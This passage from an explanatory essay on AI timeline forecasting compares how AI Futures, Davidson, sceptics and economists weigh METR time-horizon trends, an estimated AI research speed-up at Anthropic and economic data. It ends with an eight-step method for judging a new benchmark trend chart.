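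This record is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who expects an imminent slowdown or treats the fastest scenario as the baseline. But the record is small, and the forecasts that proved too low were all wrong about the same event, models' faster progress since 2024, so they are closer to one failure than to several.

### How forecasters weigh the same evidence

AI Futures has relied heavily on the time horizon, though less exclusively during 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the trend "has its flaws" but was still the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate programming. They shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 months.

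Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change amounts to 1.6 doublings, or about six months, and came from his judgement of one model rather than from the trend. His median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, saw "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons and were looking for alternatives. It is unclear which time horizon, if any, an automated coder would need, and people disagree strongly about how much the doubling time will shrink. The group added revenue and their new favourite measure, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers at AI companies. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and doubling that gain three times gives speeds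 of 2, 3 and then 5 times the speed without AI. Neither measure depends on METR's tasks or testers, so both add more evidence than another benchmark would, though nobody can measure the speed-up precisely.

METR's assessment of Anthropic then moved the group's forecasts more than any other piece of evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress at the company by a factor of 1.7. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an AI arriving before 2029 at 50%, and even in the group's most aggressive model, a speed-up this large by November had a less than 4% chance.

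When a model assigns an observation a probability below 4%, either the model or the observation may be wrong. If METR would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it was not, a forecaster who trusted the model and started at 4% would move to 25%. To go higher, the forecaster has to trust METR's estimate more than this or the model less. Lifland and colleagues discuss several ways their model may have been wrong, and they had other evidence. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3, and the public cannot see most of the evidence behind its estimate.

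The group also forecast the date with several simpler methods, most of which give a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These results are not independent. One method filters the group's model to match METR's estimate, and another extends Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI has automated. If progress at Anthropic is slower than it seems, several of the methods will be wrong at the same time.

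In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that the same evidence made him much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. The second outcome also requires that a shortage of computing power for experiments does not slow research down, and he saw only slight new evidence about that.

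Others put more weight on what Anthropic had removed. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of runaway AI progress who said the assessment "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is alarmed by the results, also wanted far more and far better concrete evidence. Both think the public evidence is weak but draw very different conclusions from it, probably in large part because they held different views before the assessment.

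Some sceptics prefer to judge AI by economic data. The writer Richard Hanania looks to market indicators and quotes a critic who answers him with METR's time horizon, the ECI and RE-Bench. Citing all three double-counts some evidence, because RE-Bench's tasks were part of METR's original suite. That leaves two largely separate measures, both of which depend mostly on tasks with checkable answers.

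Economic data can also test explanations that benchmarks cannot. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. If they are right, the acceleration may end when spending stops growing so fast, even if benchmarks measured it correctly. But markets also react to prices, shortages and expectations, and a useful model may take years to affect a company's output. Weak economic data are therefore better evidence of AI's limited effect on work so far than of slow growth in its abilities.

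### Reading a new chart

The same steps work for a chart that nobody has criticised yet. A hypothetical chart might show that the length of accounting task AI agents complete 50% of the time has doubled every five months for two years, from 5 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes. In this example, a program checks the agents' results, and a few accountants have timed the tasks.

1. Write down the claim and the forecast that depends on it. Here, the question might be when agents will complete 40-hour accounting tasks half the time. That is 4.1 doublings away, or about 20 months.
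2. Sort each criticism by whether it would change the level, rate, shape or range, and set aside any that would not affect the forecast.
3. Convert errors in level into months. If accountants who know the client would be three times as fast as the testers, the forecast moves back by 1.6 doublings, or eight months.
4. For the rate, work out how large an error would have to be to matter. If the true doubling time were ten months, the chart would have to overstate the newest results 5.3-fold relative to the oldest. Look for a cause that could be that large, such as training on the same kind of task.
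5. List what the chart has in common with the measures that agree with it, including models, scoring programs and sources of human times. Count measures with the same likely error as little more than one.
6. Look for a measure without that error, even a rough one. Accounting firms might record how often their reviewers accept an agent's work without changes.
7. Extend the trend from both a long and a short period, and treat the gap between the two dates as a minimum for the uncertainty.
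8. Write down a result that would change the forecast. In a year, the time horizon should be about 12 hours if it doubles every five months and about 5 hours if it doubles every ten. A result above 8 hours would favour the faster rate, provided that the tasks and the scoring have not changed.
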